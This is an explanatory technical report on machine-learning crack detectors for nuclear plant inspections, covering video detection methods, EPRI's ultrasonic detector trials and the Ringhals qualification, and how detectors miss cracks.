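Sun and colleagues did not estimate uncertainty in their tests for the NRC, but they expected such estimates to help people interpret a detector's output. A detector could, for example, flag any window where its networks' scores differ widely, even if the average score is low. This would catch some unfamiliar cracks but also produce more false flags. It would miss others, because networks trained on the same narrow set of cracks can all make the same mistake.

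## How does a learned detector find a crack in inspection video?

American plants use cameras more often than any other technique for in-service inspection, according to the NRC's *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* (2018). A crack is hard to tell from the scratches around it in a single frame, but the same spot appears in many frames as the camera moves. Video detectors therefore score small areas of each frame, then combine the scores for each spot across frames.

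### Why cracks are hard to see on video

For the NRC's study, PNNL, in cooperation with EPRI, tested inspection teams from commercial vendors. The teams had to report whether each test piece contained a crack and, if so, its location, direction and length. Their success depended mainly on how wide the crack's opening was. A wide opening looks dark against bright metal, whereas a tight crack may hardly show, however long it is. This is a problem because engineers use a crack's length, not its opening, to analyse how serious it is. The teams also had trouble near scratches, weld ripples and the edges of welds, where shadows can hide a crack.

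The same features mislead software. Older programs look for edges, meaning abrupt changes in brightness. Cracks on reactor components are typically tiny and low in contrast, according to *Video-based crack detection using deep learning and Naïve Bayes data fusion* (Chen and Jahanshahi, 2018), while scratches, welds and grind marks often form stronger lines. An edge-finding program set to ignore the scratches will probably ignore the crack too.

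### From frames to scores

Fu-Chen Chen and Mohammad Jahanshahi of Purdue University proposed a solution in *NB-CNN* (2017). Their method uses a convolutional neural network (CNN) to score small patches of each frame and naive Bayes (NB), a statistical rule, to combine the scores. The Purdue group's patent application, *Methods and Systems for Crack Detection* (2017), gives the steps in detail.

The software cuts each frame of 720 by 540 pixels into about 4,000 patches of 120 by 120. Each patch starts 8 pixels from the last, so neighbouring patches overlap by 93%. A neural network scores each patch, and a score above 0.5 counts as a possible crack. In validation, the network could find 99.9% of the cracked patches while wrongly marking 0.1% of the sound ones, a rate that still means about four false marks per frame. The software analyses roughly one frame per second, since successive frames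 show mostly the same metal.

The software then measures how far the camera has moved between frames by finding the shift that best matches the central block of one frame to the next. Adding up these shifts gives every patch a position on the metal, so the software can collect all the scores for one spot. This works only if the camera slides past the surface at a constant distance. If it tilts or zooms, the software may group patches that show different places.

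The Purdue group avoided the simpler approach of stitching the frames into one large picture and searching that, because blending overlapping frames can blur or even erase fine lines.

### Combining the scores

The software considers every spot that scores above 0.5 in at least one frame, and includes the low scores from other frames as well. To weigh them, the developers used validation patches to estimate how often cracked patches produce a given score s, written f(s | crack), and how often sound patches do, written f(s | sound). The ratio of the two measures how strongly the score favours a crack. The rule adds up the logarithms of these ratios over all the frames that show the spot, and treats the spot as cracked if

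Σ [ln f(sᵢ | crack) − ln f(sᵢ | sound)] > θ

where θ is a threshold. To accept a spot when a crack is more likely than not, θ should equal ln[P(sound) / P(crack)]. If 1 spot in 100 is cracked, this is ln 99, or about 4.6.

In an invented example, four frames show a crack, and four others show a scratch that looks like a crack in only the first of those four.

| Frame | Crack: score | Ratio | Logarithm | Scratch: score | Ratio | Logarithm |
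|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1/2 | −0.69 | 0.1 | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.2 | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| All four | | 162 | 5.1 | | 1/36 | −3.6 |

The crack passes the threshold of 4.6 despite its poor second frame. The scratch does not pass, although its first frame is good enough that it would be indistinguishable from the crack on that frame alone.

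A crack usually covers many spots, so after discarding spots with low sums, the software groups the rest into clusters. It adds up the sums within each cluster and compares the total with a second threshold. If the total exceeds that threshold, the software draws a box around the cluster in every frame where it appears.

### Are the frames really independent?

Adding the logarithms is correct only if the frames are independent, meaning that once we know whether a spot is cracked, knowing its score in one frame does not help predict its score in the next. Chen and Jahanshahi (2022), in *Methods and Systems for Crack Detection Using a Fully Convolutional Network*, justify the assumption by noting that the network analyses each frame separately. But this does not make the errors independent, because successive frames show the same metal under the same lamp from nearly the same angle. A scratch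 that resembles a crack in one frame will probably resemble one in the next.

Suppose a scratch scores 0.8 in all four frames. With the ratios above, the sum is 4 × 1.39, or about 5.5, so the software reports a crack. If the frames are nearly identical, they contain little more evidence than one frame, which would contribute only 1.39.

The assumption that frames are independent can also hide a real crack. The patent application works through an example for the group's older detector, which used yes-or-no detections instead of scores. In the example, the detector finds a suspicious spot in 11 of 15 frames. The calculation assumes that it would detect a real crack in 90% of frames and a false one in 40%, and that 10% of such spots are real. The resulting probability of a crack is 39%, so the software discards the spot. The probability is this low because each of the four misses divides the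 odds of a crack by 6, for a combined factor of 1,296. If a single shadow caused all four, they should count roughly as one miss, and the probability would be about 99%. That figure is too high, since the 11 detections are not independent either, but the result clearly depends heavily on the assumption.

Chen and Jahanshahi chose the thresholds by trying different values on data, which compensates for some of the error. For single spots, the best threshold was −28. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, this means keeping a spot even when the odds against a crack are more than a trillion to one. The first threshold can be lenient because a second one follows, but odds this extreme are not believable. The sums are better understood as a way of ranking spots, which can be useful even if the frames are correlated.

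A threshold chosen this way may not suit other videos. If the camera moves more slowly, each spot appears in more frames and the sums grow, although the extra frames add little new evidence. The Purdue group found that performance varied little with the first threshold, but only on its own recordings.

### What the tests measured

EPRI supplied videos of 20 underwater specimens representing internal reactor components, according to Purdue University's *System uses 'deep learning' to detect cracks in nuclear reactors* (2017). The developers cut out sample patches and made more of the cracked ones by rotating, flipping and changing the brightness of the originals. This gave 147,344 cracked patches and 149,460 uncracked ones. The test data contained 2,885 frames from 65 segments of 20 videos.

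A detection counted as a hit if the software's box and a hand-drawn box around the crack overlapped by more than half of their combined area. The main result was a hit rate of 98.3% with 0.1 false positives per frame, but other settings of the second threshold gave different results.

| False positives per frame | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.3% |
| 0.05 | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% |

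Two hours of video at one frame per second contain 7,200 frames, so the headline setting would produce about 720 false boxes. Many would be repeats, because the same scratch can cause a false box in several frames. The strictest setting would cut this to about 72 but miss almost 9% of crack appearances.

The older detector, which relied on hand-designed measures of surface texture, reached a hit rate of only 82.1% at 0.1 false positives per frame. The group also measured how often each method scores a cracked patch higher than a sound one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 99.999% for NB-CNN's network and 99.8% for the older detector. Among conventional methods, it was 88.2% for Gabor filters, which respond to lines of a given width and direction, and 54.8% for morphological operations, which pick out shapes by thickening and thinning them.

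Combining frames greatly reduced the number of missed cracks. At 0.1 false positives per frame, the software missed 8.0% of crack appearances when it grouped patches within each frame separately, compared with 1.7% when it grouped them across frames. The choice of formula mattered much less. On a summary measure of hits against false positives, naive Bayes scored 96.8%, while counting the frames in which a spot looked cracked scored 95.5%. The method's success therefore comes mostly from looking at each spot more than once, and the doubtful independence assumption contributes little.

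The hit rate counts every appearance of a crack in a frame, so one crack that is easy to see can produce dozens of hits, and a difficult one might account for most of the misses. Chen and Jahanshahi excluded from the test any frame that had supplied training patches, but other frames of the same video can show the same crack. The test is therefore weak evidence about cracks on components that were not in the training data. The 2019 ultrasonic comparison by Virkkunen and colleagues has the same problem. Chen and Jahanshahi also did not compare the network with inspectors, and mention doing so only as a future possibility.

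*Detection of Cracks in Nuclear Power Plant Using Spatial-Temporal Grouping* also groups suspicious patches across space and time before classifying them, and applies this method to 17 videos with nearly 150,000 frames.

NB-CNN was also slow, taking 2.55 seconds per frame, or about five hours for two hours of video. It would have needed about 34 hours for the same length of video from the full high-definition cameras that plants were beginning to adopt. Its 2022 successor processes the whole frame in one pass, so overlapping patches share most of the calculation. It takes 0.017 seconds per frame at the original size and 0.1 seconds in high definition, which cuts the time for two hours of video to about 2 and 12 minutes respectively. The successor detected cracks about as well, with an average precision (a summary of how many flagged boxes are correct across a range of thresholds) of 98.6%,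 compared with 98.3% for NB-CNN.

The successor also converts scores into evidence differently. Ratios estimated from a limited number of patches fluctuate, so a higher score could sometimes count as weaker evidence of a crack than a lower one. Chen and Jahanshahi replaced these ratios with a smooth curve, a ln[s / (1 − s)] + b, where s is the score and a and b are fitted constants, so that the evidence for a crack always rises with the score.

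### Requiring several detections in a row

In *Enhanced Video-Level Anomaly Feature Detection for Nuclear Power Plant Component Inspections* (2023), Fei, West and colleagues tried a simpler rule on superheaters, which heat steam beyond its boiling point. Inspectors look inside with an endoscope, a small camera on a flexible tube. A video typically lasts about two hours, but only a few minutes of it may show crack-like features.

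The software divides each analysed frame into fixed regions of 224 by 224 pixels, and a network labels each region as cracked or not. The team trained and tested the network on 1,600 regions, half of them with crack-like features, and took the training and test regions from different videos. The network found 91% of the crack-like features in the test regions. The software counts a region as cracked only if the network also marked it in a set number of previous frames. If that number is two and the software analyses every third frame, a detection in frame 1,000 counts only if the network also marked the region in frames 994 and 997.

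Requiring detections in consecutive frames removed many false detections, such as those caused by tube holes, stains and reflections. The network may mistake a reflection for a crack in one frame but not in the next. The rule is easy to understand and needs no estimated probabilities, but it ignores the strength of each detection and does not allow for a single miss. Suppose the network detects a crack in two frames, misses it in a blurred third frame and detects it in two more. A rule requiring three detections in a row would reject the crack. If the four detections each scored 0.9 and the blurred frame 0.3, the Purdue sum would be about 8.1, well above the threshold of 4.6 in the earlier example. The count also restarts when a crack moves from one fixed region into the next, whereas NB-CNN corrects for the camera's movement.

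Fei and colleagues warn that requiring too many frames can remove features that appear only briefly. In their final settings, the software analysed every third frame of 25-frame-per-second video, and a region needed two detections in a row to count. The software selected a clip for the engineer only if at least 6 frames in a window of 15 analysed frames were positive. Because the first detection in a run does not count, the engineer sees a clip of a crack only if it is visible in at least seven analysed frames, which span 0.72 seconds, even if the network detects it every time. NB-CNN can also miss brief appearances. At one frame per second, a crack visible for 0.7 seconds has about a 30% chance of falling between two analysed frames.

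With these settings, the software reduced a test video of nearly four minutes to three clips, which included every crack-like feature in the inspection report. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one video, and the report would not list cracks the inspectors had missed.

### Graphite cores and fuel canisters

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have graphite-brick cores with channels for the fuel. The bricks can crack as they age, and inspectors film the channel walls. West and Murray, two of Fei's co-authors, had worked on these inspections for years. They published a method for generating images of the core from the video with colleagues in 2016, and one for detecting and sizing cracks with Devereux in 2019.

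According to Fei and colleagues, the crack detector used a "bag of visual words". This method builds a vocabulary of typical image fragments and classifies each region by how often each fragment occurs in it. It does not record how the fragments are arranged, although their arrangement helps to distinguish a continuous crack from scattered dark marks. Convolutional networks use this arrangement, but Fei and colleagues found few applications of them in the nuclear sector. They suggest this may be because examples of damage are scarce and the rules on synthetic data are strict.

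In *Automated detection of corrosion in used nuclear fuel dry storage canisters*, Papamarkou, Guy and colleagues (2020) applied such networks to still images of the stainless steel canisters that store used fuel. They divided 166 photographs of laboratory specimens into 37,719 tiles and labelled a tile as corroded if it showed rust, pitting or stress corrosion cracks. Their three networks found 75% to 83% of the corroded tiles in the test set and wrongly marked 2% to 3% of the intact ones as corroded.

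An average photograph contained 227 tiles, so even a photograph of an intact surface would have about five or six tiles wrongly marked as corroded. The team therefore classified a photograph as showing corrosion only if the number of marked tiles exceeded a limit, which was 13 for one of the networks. On 33 test photographs, each network missed at most one of the 17 that showed corrosion and wrongly flagged at most two of the 16 that did not.

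The limit has the same drawback as requiring several frames in a row. A short crack that crosses ten tiles would not be enough to flag the photograph, even if the network marked all ten. The results also do not show how well the networks find cracks without rust, because the labels combine both kinds of damage.

### What plants use, and what remains research

Video detectors are less advanced than the ultrasonic detector at Ringhals. Purdue Research Foundation's *Remote Image Analysis for Crack Detection* puts NB-CNN at technology readiness level 5 out of 9, which means that it has worked in realistic test conditions but is not yet a finished system proven in operation. Fei and colleagues tested their software on a recording of a plant inspection and did not rely on it during the inspection.

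EPRI is developing its own tools. A guide from EPRI (2025) lists software for the "Assisted Analysis of Remote Visual Examination" as version 0.1 beta, without performance figures, and lists real-time visual inspection as a subject for future research. EPRI also has projects on images of fuel assemblies, the inside of reactor vessels and containment buildings (the large structures that enclose reactors). *Automated Analysis of Remote Visual Inspection of Containment Buildings* describes one model that classifies images and another that locates defects. According to the report, the small number of examples of corrosion and of concrete breaking away may limit performance on both.

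In December 2025, EPRI Journal described AI for visual inspection of reactor internals as still under development. The planned tool would highlight areas of the video for an inspector to examine. Utilities were only beginning to explore whether such tools could make inspections more consistent and reviews shorter.

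## How are detectors used alongside inspectors in plants?

Plants can use the same detector in several ways, and the consequences of a missed crack differ greatly between them. An inspector who reads all the data can still find a crack that the detector did not flag, but if the inspector reads only the flagged parts, the crack stays in the component at least until the next inspection. Plants have tried both approaches, mainly on reactor vessel lids.

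### Four ways to divide the reading

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes guidance on how nuclear plants should qualify their inspections. Its Recommended Practice 13, *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), distinguishes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the inspector reads | Who answers for an unflagged region |
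|---|---|---|
| Backup: the detector screens the data after an independent human reading | Everything, before seeing any flags | The inspector |
| Alerts: the detector marks suspicious areas for an inspector who still reads everything | Everything, with the flags in view | The inspector |
| Prescreening: the detector reads everything and the inspector need review only its flags | The flagged areas, and the rest if he chooses | The detector |
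| Autonomous analysis: the detector works alone | Nothing | The detector |

Using the detector as a backup is the most cautious of these approaches. A qualified inspector reads all the data, and the detector's results may then point to a crack that he missed or cast doubt on one that he reported. ENIQ considers whether the inspector's reading makes it unnecessary to qualify the detector, but concludes that plants should qualify a detector however they use it, because its results can influence people even when the two readings are meant to be independent. EPRI's February 2025 guide for utilities, however, states that a detector used as a backup needs no qualification.

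The harm a poor detector can do depends on how the plant resolves disagreements between detector and inspector. If the detector can only add places to examine, a poor one wastes time but cannot remove a crack from the report. But if inspectors may withdraw a finding because the detector did not flag the spot, a poor detector can lead them to drop a real crack they had correctly identified.

When a detector is used to alert inspectors to possible cracks, they are still responsible for the whole data set, but ENIQ wants the detector qualified because inspectors see its flags while they read the data. This arrangement saves little time unless inspectors give the unflagged data less attention than before, in which case the plant has moved towards prescreening without deciding to.

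Of the arrangements that keep a person involved, prescreening saves the most time. If the detector flags 2% of the data, nobody has to look at the other 98%. ENIQ writes that the detector takes over responsibility for the areas where it finds nothing. Nobody can hold software to account, so in practice the plant's owner relies on evidence about the detector instead of a person's reading. ENIQ therefore wants the qualification to focus on whether the detector finds flaws and locates them correctly. In 2022, EPRI suggested a variation in which the inspector also reads some of the data on either side of each flag.

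ENIQ puts some data processing in the same category as prescreening. For example, before the inspector sees the data, a program might transform it in a way that no person could. The inspector then reads all of the output, but the reading depends on how the program transformed the data.

Autonomous analysis would require qualifying every part of the task, including identifying the type and size of a flaw from its signal. Current research in the United States aims to assist people instead, according to slides from PNNL (2025). Removing human review would require substantial further evidence and changes to the regulations, according to EPRI Journal.

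### The older precedent: steam generator tubes

Inspectors have worked with automated analysis for much longer on steam generators, the heat exchangers in which hot reactor water boils separate water to make steam for the turbine. Each has thousands of thin tubes, which inspectors examine with eddy current probes. Elen and colleagues cite these examinations as a case where automated analysis already supports people.

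At American plants, two parties usually analyse the tube data independently, and software can do the work of one of them. Resolution analysts then compare the two sets of results and decide what to report where the results differ.

Suppose the human analysts report 12 spots and the software reports 15, with 10 in common. The resolution analysts look at the 7 spots that appear on only one list, 2 from the human analysts and 5 from the software. If the plant used the same software for prescreening, people would review its 15 spots and might never see the other 2. If one of those 2 were a real crack, the plant would miss it, and there would be no disagreement to alert anyone. Comparing the lists catches a missed crack only if the analysts and the software both examine the same data and at least one of them reports it.

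The precedent therefore supports using a detector as a second reader much more than using it for prescreening. It also comes from an easier task, because the tubes are thin and nearly identical. Much of the software applies rules people wrote, such as limits on signal strength, so an analyst can see why it reported a spot.

### EPRI's field trial of 2022

EPRI first tried its detector in early 2022, during an outage at an American plant whose owner had volunteered. Trueflaw, the Finnish company that also sells Box, developed the model, according to its *AI Evaluation of Ultrasonic Test Data Successfully Completed During Field Trials* (2022).

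The detector runs on a small computer that the analysts connect on site. They copy an ultrasonic file to it as they would to an external drive, and it produces a report that opens in a web browser. The data do not leave the plant. Czeszumska (2026) shows in *AI in Action* that EPRI still deployed the detector this way in 2026.

The trial ran in parallel with the official inspection, which did not depend on the detector. The plant's inspection vendor read all the data in the usual way, while EPRI's analysts and their contractor worked separately with the detector. The utility's inspection staff passed the data to the EPRI group as crews collected it, controlled any contact between the two groups and reviewed both sets of results.

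Before the examination began, EPRI's team practised on the data from the previous outage. The detector flagged about 5% of the data, including places where earlier repairs had left indications buried in the metal. The analysis took four hours, and the analyst estimated from experience that it would have taken nearly three days without the detector.

Many of the flags came from the ends of the tubes, which gave a harmless signal that the detector consistently marked as suspicious. The team retrained the model on site with three files from the previous outage to ignore this signal, then used benchmark data to check that it still found flaws. The flag rate on the previous outage's data fell from 5% to 2%, but some improvement was to be expected because those data included the three training files. The rate was also about 2% on the new outage's data, which is better evidence because the model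 had not seen those recordings.

Retraining a detector to treat a signal as harmless may also teach it to ignore a crack that looks similar or lies in the same place. Analysts at Palisades made much the same mistake when they took a crack for a feature of the tube's shape. EPRI's check on benchmark data guards against this only if the data include cracks near the ends of tubes.

In the new outage, the detector processed data from all 78 penetrations. It reduced the data for review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet (7 km to 141 m), or from about 300 feet per penetration to 6. The analysts spent an average of about 4 minutes on each penetration, or a little over five hours for the whole lid. That included writing down what had triggered every flag, which a normal inspection would not require.

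The size of the saving is uncertain because EPRI compared the detector with estimates of the conventional reading time. Reading the data in four hours instead of nearly three days is about 18 times faster if a day means 24 hours, but about nine times faster if it means a 12-hour shift. EPRI later described a field trial in which the review took about four hours instead of four days. PNNL estimated 90 minutes per penetration, at which rate one analyst would need 117 hours for 78 penetrations. By any of these estimates, the detector saved most of the reading time. It did not speed up the scanning, however, so it shortens an outage only if other work is waiting for the analysts.

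EPRI reports that the detector flagged all the relevant locations and that the analysis with it gave the same results as the vendor's. This is a fair test of whether inspectors using the detector would miss anything they now find, but it is a weaker test of crack detection. EPRI did not report how many relevant indications the lid contained or whether any of them was a new crack, and the results would still have matched if both groups had missed the same crack.

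The analysts' notes on each flag show what an inspector would spend time on. About 56% of the flags came from strong signals at the edge of the weld or from mechanical marks on the tube. EPRI considers these flags justified because a person has to decide what such signals are. It counted only about 13% of the flags as false, those with no identifiable cause in the tube. This definition is generous, since EPRI expects most flagged signals to come from normal features of the tube and weld. The inspector judges a short series of doubtful signals, nearly all of them harmless, instead of searching long stretches of uneventful data.

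### Tests on flaws that people had missed, and on mock-ups

The field trial provided little evidence about missed cracks, but EPRI had also run the detector on old data from an American plant where analysts had overlooked or misjudged axial cracks at the inner surface in several successive inspections. EPRI does not name the plant, though the description fits Palisades. The detector flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region in every inspection and some unflawed data.

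This is the most encouraging of the 2022 results because the cracks were real and qualified analysts had missed them. But a flag only shows an inspector where to look. It would probably have helped analysts who hadn't noticed a signal. Those who had seen the signal and judged it harmless might have reconsidered, or they might have dismissed it again. EPRI ran the detector on these data but did not test how inspectors would perform with it.

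The flag rate was high because most of these recordings came from an inspection set-up that was rare in the training data. The detector raised more flags on the unfamiliar data but missed none of the flaws. When a detector starts to perform poorly, ENIQ expects false calls to increase before misses do, because an inspection has far more opportunities for false calls than for misses. It therefore recommends monitoring the false-call rate as an early warning. Data from one plant cannot establish that this warning always comes before the misses.

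EPRI also ran a mock qualification that used more than five times as much data as the usual American test of an inspection procedure. The test pieces contained small and large flaws at both surfaces of the tube, in axial, circumferential and slanting directions, as well as craze cracking (a network of fine surface cracks). The detector flagged all the flawed regions.

| EPRI study (2022) | Share of data flagged | Result |
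|---|---|---|
| New reactor lid before service, 65 penetrations | Under 1% | No flaws to find |
| Field trial, previous outage | 5%, then 2% after retraining | Flagged the known repaired places |
| Field trial, current outage, 78 penetrations | 2% | Same results as the vendor's full reading |
| Old data with flaws that people had missed | 13% | Flagged all flawed regions |
| Mock qualification | 13% to 59% | Flagged all flawed regions |

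The flag rates in the mock qualification were high mainly because the test pieces were full of flaws, but they still make the result less impressive than it sounds. A program that flagged 59% of the regions at random would have a 59% chance of catching any one flaw. Its chance of catching ten in a row would be only about 0.5%, so the detector clearly did better than chance. EPRI did not give a separate flag rate for the unflawed parts of the test pieces, which is needed to judge how selective the detector was.

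The variation in flag rate also affects planning. Out of 4.4 miles of data, a plant with a familiar set-up might have 463 feet to review, while a plant with a 13% flag rate would have about 3,000 feet. Utilities can estimate their own rate in advance by running the detector on data from their last outage. The rate averaged about 3% across the detector's field trials, according to EPRI Journal, with the model set to favour detection even if that meant more flags.

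### Ringhals, 2025

In all these studies, the detector had no part in an official inspection. Vattenfall wanted to go further at Ringhals and shorten outages by having the detector screen all the data before the analysts saw any. Leif Esp, the EPRI manager who worked with the utility, told EPRI Journal that his team had considered this an aggressive first step.

Swedish regulations require plants to inspect reactor vessels with qualified systems, according to Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*, a set of requirements for in-service inspection. The detector therefore had to pass a formal test. Trueflaw and EPRI had developed the detector, Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) issued the qualification, according to Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025).

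Ringhals had no suitable mock-ups, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and SQC assessed and approved them. EPRI had also helped to develop the detector that the mock-ups were used to test. The test was still meaningful if the developers had kept the blind mock-ups out of the training data, and a separate body judged the result.

The qualification had an open part, which used known flaws, and a blind part. In the blind part, the detector had to flag every flaw before any analyst could see the data. It passed, and the analysts then took their own part of the test using the detector's flags. According to Esp, every analyst who took it passed.

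EPRI had proposed much the same sequence in 2022, except that candidates would see only the flagged regions. At Ringhals they had access to the whole data set, so a careful candidate could have looked beyond the flags. The pass rate shows that people with both the flags and the full data could meet the standard, but not how they would have done with the flags alone or without the detector.

The inspection began around the start of June 2025. Accounts conflict on how much of the data the analysts reviewed. Trueflaw's press release, dated 3 June, describes prescreening. A slide in EPRI's *Long Term Operations (LTO) Research Topics* (2025) similarly describes a Level III technician, the highest grade of inspector, reviewing flagged areas in the June outage instead of all the data. But Esp told EPRI Journal that the analysts at first reviewed 100% of the data because they did not trust the detector.

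These accounts are consistent if they refer to different times. The qualified method was prescreening, which allows but does not require an inspector to read more than the flags. Early in the first outage, the analysts chose to read everything. Within several days, they were confident that the detector was missing nothing, and they appear to have relied on its flags from then on. In the second outage, Vattenfall used prescreening from the start. The press release and the slide describe the method as designed, and Esp's account adds what people did while they were getting used to it.

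The plant thus moved from an arrangement close to alerts, in which the analysts read the unflagged data and were responsible for them, to one in which it relied on the qualification result for those data. EPRI Journal attributes the change to the analysts' growing confidence and doesn't mention a set number of penetrations to read first or a rule for how much agreement was enough.

What the analysts could learn from double-checking the detector depends on how many cracks the lid contained. If it had none, the detector could not have missed any, and days of agreement would not be evidence that it could find them. Even if the lid had five cracks and the detector flagged them all, its true detection rate could have been as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The check was better suited to showing that the detector worked properly on the plant's data and did not overlook signals that the analysts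 would have reported. The blind trial is much stronger evidence of the detector's ability to find cracks than the analysts' experience in the outage.

Vattenfall probably started with Unit 3. Energy Central's *2025 EPRI Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* reports that the first fully qualified inspection took place there, and EPRI Journal mentions two consecutive outages at two units. The second was presumably at Unit 4, for which the detector is also qualified.

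The inspection reduced the effort of reviewing data by up to 95%, according to Energy Central. This is plausible, since analysts in the 2022 trial spent about 4 minutes on a penetration that would conventionally take 90, a reduction of 96%. However, 95% is the best case, and the figure comes from the announcement of an award that EPRI gave Vattenfall for using EPRI's own tools. Esp also said the overall examination took less time, but gave no figure.

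Almost everything public about the detector's performance in plants comes from EPRI and Trueflaw. Repetition can make this evidence look broader than it is. For example, *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), follows Trueflaw's press release almost word for word, including its claim that work that took hours now takes minutes. The developers' figures may well be right, and SQC's approval gives some outside support for the detection results. Readers who want independent measurements have to turn to laboratory tests such as PNNL's, which use mock-ups.

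### After Ringhals

According to EPRI Journal, by August 2026 the detector was qualified for Ringhals 3 and 4, and utilities were using it to help oversee inspections at three American plants. NRC staff had observed some of the American work. Inspectors at Ringhals are allowed to skip data that the detector hasn't flagged. At the American plants, the utility uses the detector to check its vendor's work, but the official result is still based on the vendor's reading.

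Oversight is an attractive first use for a detector because a utility's staff rarely have time during an outage to reread everything a vendor has analysed, but they can review 2% or 3% of it. They can also use the detector's flags from the previous outage's data to decide which penetrations to inspect first and to show inspectors what to expect. However, inspectors who have seen these flags no longer read the data fully independently of the detector.

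EPRI also proposes using the detector for the independent secondary review that the industry now requires, and suggests that plants might then need fewer qualified examiners. At Palisades and Shearon Harris, any second reading would have been an improvement. But if the reviewer looks only at what the detector flags, the whole lid gets one reading by a person and one by the detector. That could be better than two human readings if the detector finds cracks that people tend to miss, and worse if it misses cracks that a second person would have caught.

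According to the same guide, American vendors can already write procedures that include the detector and submit them for qualification. The qualification process was still being developed in January 2026, when the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) listed the agency's annual exchange with the industry, including a presentation on developing an AI qualification protocol. In June 2026, PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* reported that the laboratory was still evaluating an AI tool that screens ultrasonic data.

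Updating a detector already in use is difficult because its qualification applies only to the frozen model. The on-site retraining in 2022 removed more than half of the flags, but it would have invalidated a qualification. A plant that finds a harmless signal causing hundreds of flags must therefore accept them for the rest of the outage or return to the conventional method. ENIQ outlines a compromise in which the frozen model is used for inspections while a second copy continues to learn from new inspection data. Inspectors may not use the second copy's results until a later version has passed its own qualification. EPRI is working on a process for requalifying a detector whenever its algorithm changes.

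Detectors for other components are at an earlier stage. EPRI planned field trials of further applications for 2024 and 2025, and a demonstration of prototypes for manual ultrasonic testing in 2026. Manual testing does not fit easily into ENIQ's scheme. A detector could alert the inspector while he moves the probe, but without a recording nobody could go back and check for anything both had missed.

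## Which cracks can a detector miss?

A detector can miss a crack for four main reasons. The recording may contain no usable signal from the crack, the signal may be unlike anything in the training data, the detector may give the signal a score below the threshold, or the software may find the crack but report it misleadingly. An inspector who reads all the data could still catch the crack in every case except the first.

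| Cause | Example | Could an inspector reading all the data find the crack? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable signal | The probe loses contact, or the beam never reaches the crack | No, though he may notice that the recording is poor | Scan again, perhaps with another probe |
| Unfamiliar signal | The crack lies behind a weld, and the network learned from flaws in front of one | Often | Train on similar data |
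| Score below the threshold | A faint crack tip scores 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5 | Often | Lower the threshold and accept more false flags |
| Misleading report | Two cracks appear as one entry, or the box lies beside the crack | Usually | Improve the output and show the surrounding data |

When a detector misses a crack because its signal is unfamiliar, it has usually given the crack a low score, so it is not always clear whether the training data or the threshold caused the miss. If the crack still scores higher than nearly all the sound metal, lowering the threshold will catch it with few extra false flags. If it scores no higher than sound metal, lowering the threshold will mostly add false flags, and the network needs different training.

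### Cracks that leave no usable signal

Ultrasonic testing works only if the sound reaches the crack and enough of it returns to the probe. At North Anna, the probes probably sent the sound into the metal at the wrong angle, and a detector connected to them would have had no more information than the inspectors did. Welds also commonly interfere with the sound. Sun and colleagues scanned the same saw cut from both sides of a weld and got a noisier image when the sound had to cross the weld first.

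Lost contact between the probe and the metal is easier to notice because it usually weakens the echo from the far wall too. But the detector may not reveal it, since a network produces a result for any input, as Sun and colleagues point out. It will probably give a blank stretch of recording a low score, and the inspector will see an unflagged area, as he would for sound metal. Plants therefore need a separate check of recording quality. In the tubes of a reactor's lid, that check cannot simply discard weak data, because a gap in the lateral wave can mean either poor contact or a crack at the inner surface.

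Software can also remove a signal that the probe did record. Sun and colleagues cropped the surface noise from the top of each image and the repeated echoes from the bottom, because both interfered with detection. For one plate they kept 1,500 of the 4,490 points in each trace and then reduced these to 400. This was reasonable for their specimens, but the network would miss any crack signal in the discarded part. An inspector could still find it in the original file.

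### Three misses among 40 flaws

The most useful independent figures for a commercial detector come from Elen and colleagues, who tested Box for the NRC at Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge national laboratories. On dissimilar metal welds, the April 2025 version missed three flaws and had a detection rate of 92.5%, which implies that it found 37 of 40. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 81.5% to 99.2%. At the lower bound, Box would miss almost one flaw in five.

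A newer version found all 40 flaws but made more false calls. With a sample that small, its true detection rate could be as low as 93%, at 95% confidence. The evidence of improvement also comes from only three flaws, which the laboratory had already used to test the earlier version.

Elen and colleagues also report a "false call probability" of 44%. They describe it as the likelihood of incorrectly identifying flaws but do not specify what it is a percentage of. They also give a precision of 0.44, which means that 44% of the indications they counted were real flaws. If the 37 correct indications were 44% of the total, there were about 84 indications, of which about 47 were false, or 56% rather than 44%. The reported "false call probability" may be the precision under the wrong name, or it may be a rate per unflawed area that happens to have the same value.

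The reported accuracy of 0.42 has a similar problem. Accuracy normally counts the sound places that a detector correctly leaves alone, but a detector that draws boxes does not divide sound metal into countable places. Elen and colleagues therefore left these out and, roughly, divided the 37 hits by the total of 37 hits, 47 false calls and 3 misses. The result is a poor guide to how much sound metal an inspector would have to review. To show that, Elen and colleagues would need to report false calls per metre of weld, as the PINC and PARENT trials did for human inspectors.

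Box had an important advantage in the test because the laboratory scanned the mock-ups by the same procedure that had produced Box's training data. The laboratory also left out cast stainless steel, which had no applicable procedure. Most of the mock-ups contained circumferential thermal fatigue cracks and a few machined notches. The 92.5% is therefore an estimate for familiar inspection conditions and fairly familiar kinds of flaw. It does not cover axial cracks, which inspectors found harder in the round robins, and it is weak evidence about stress corrosion cracks, the main concern in these welds.

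*Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* dates the newer version to July 2025, a month later than the slides do. The laboratory also plans to evaluate detectors for reactor lids, core shrouds, manual phased-array testing and video.

### Low scores and misleading reports

Elen and colleagues do not report why Box missed the three flaws, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would have caught them.

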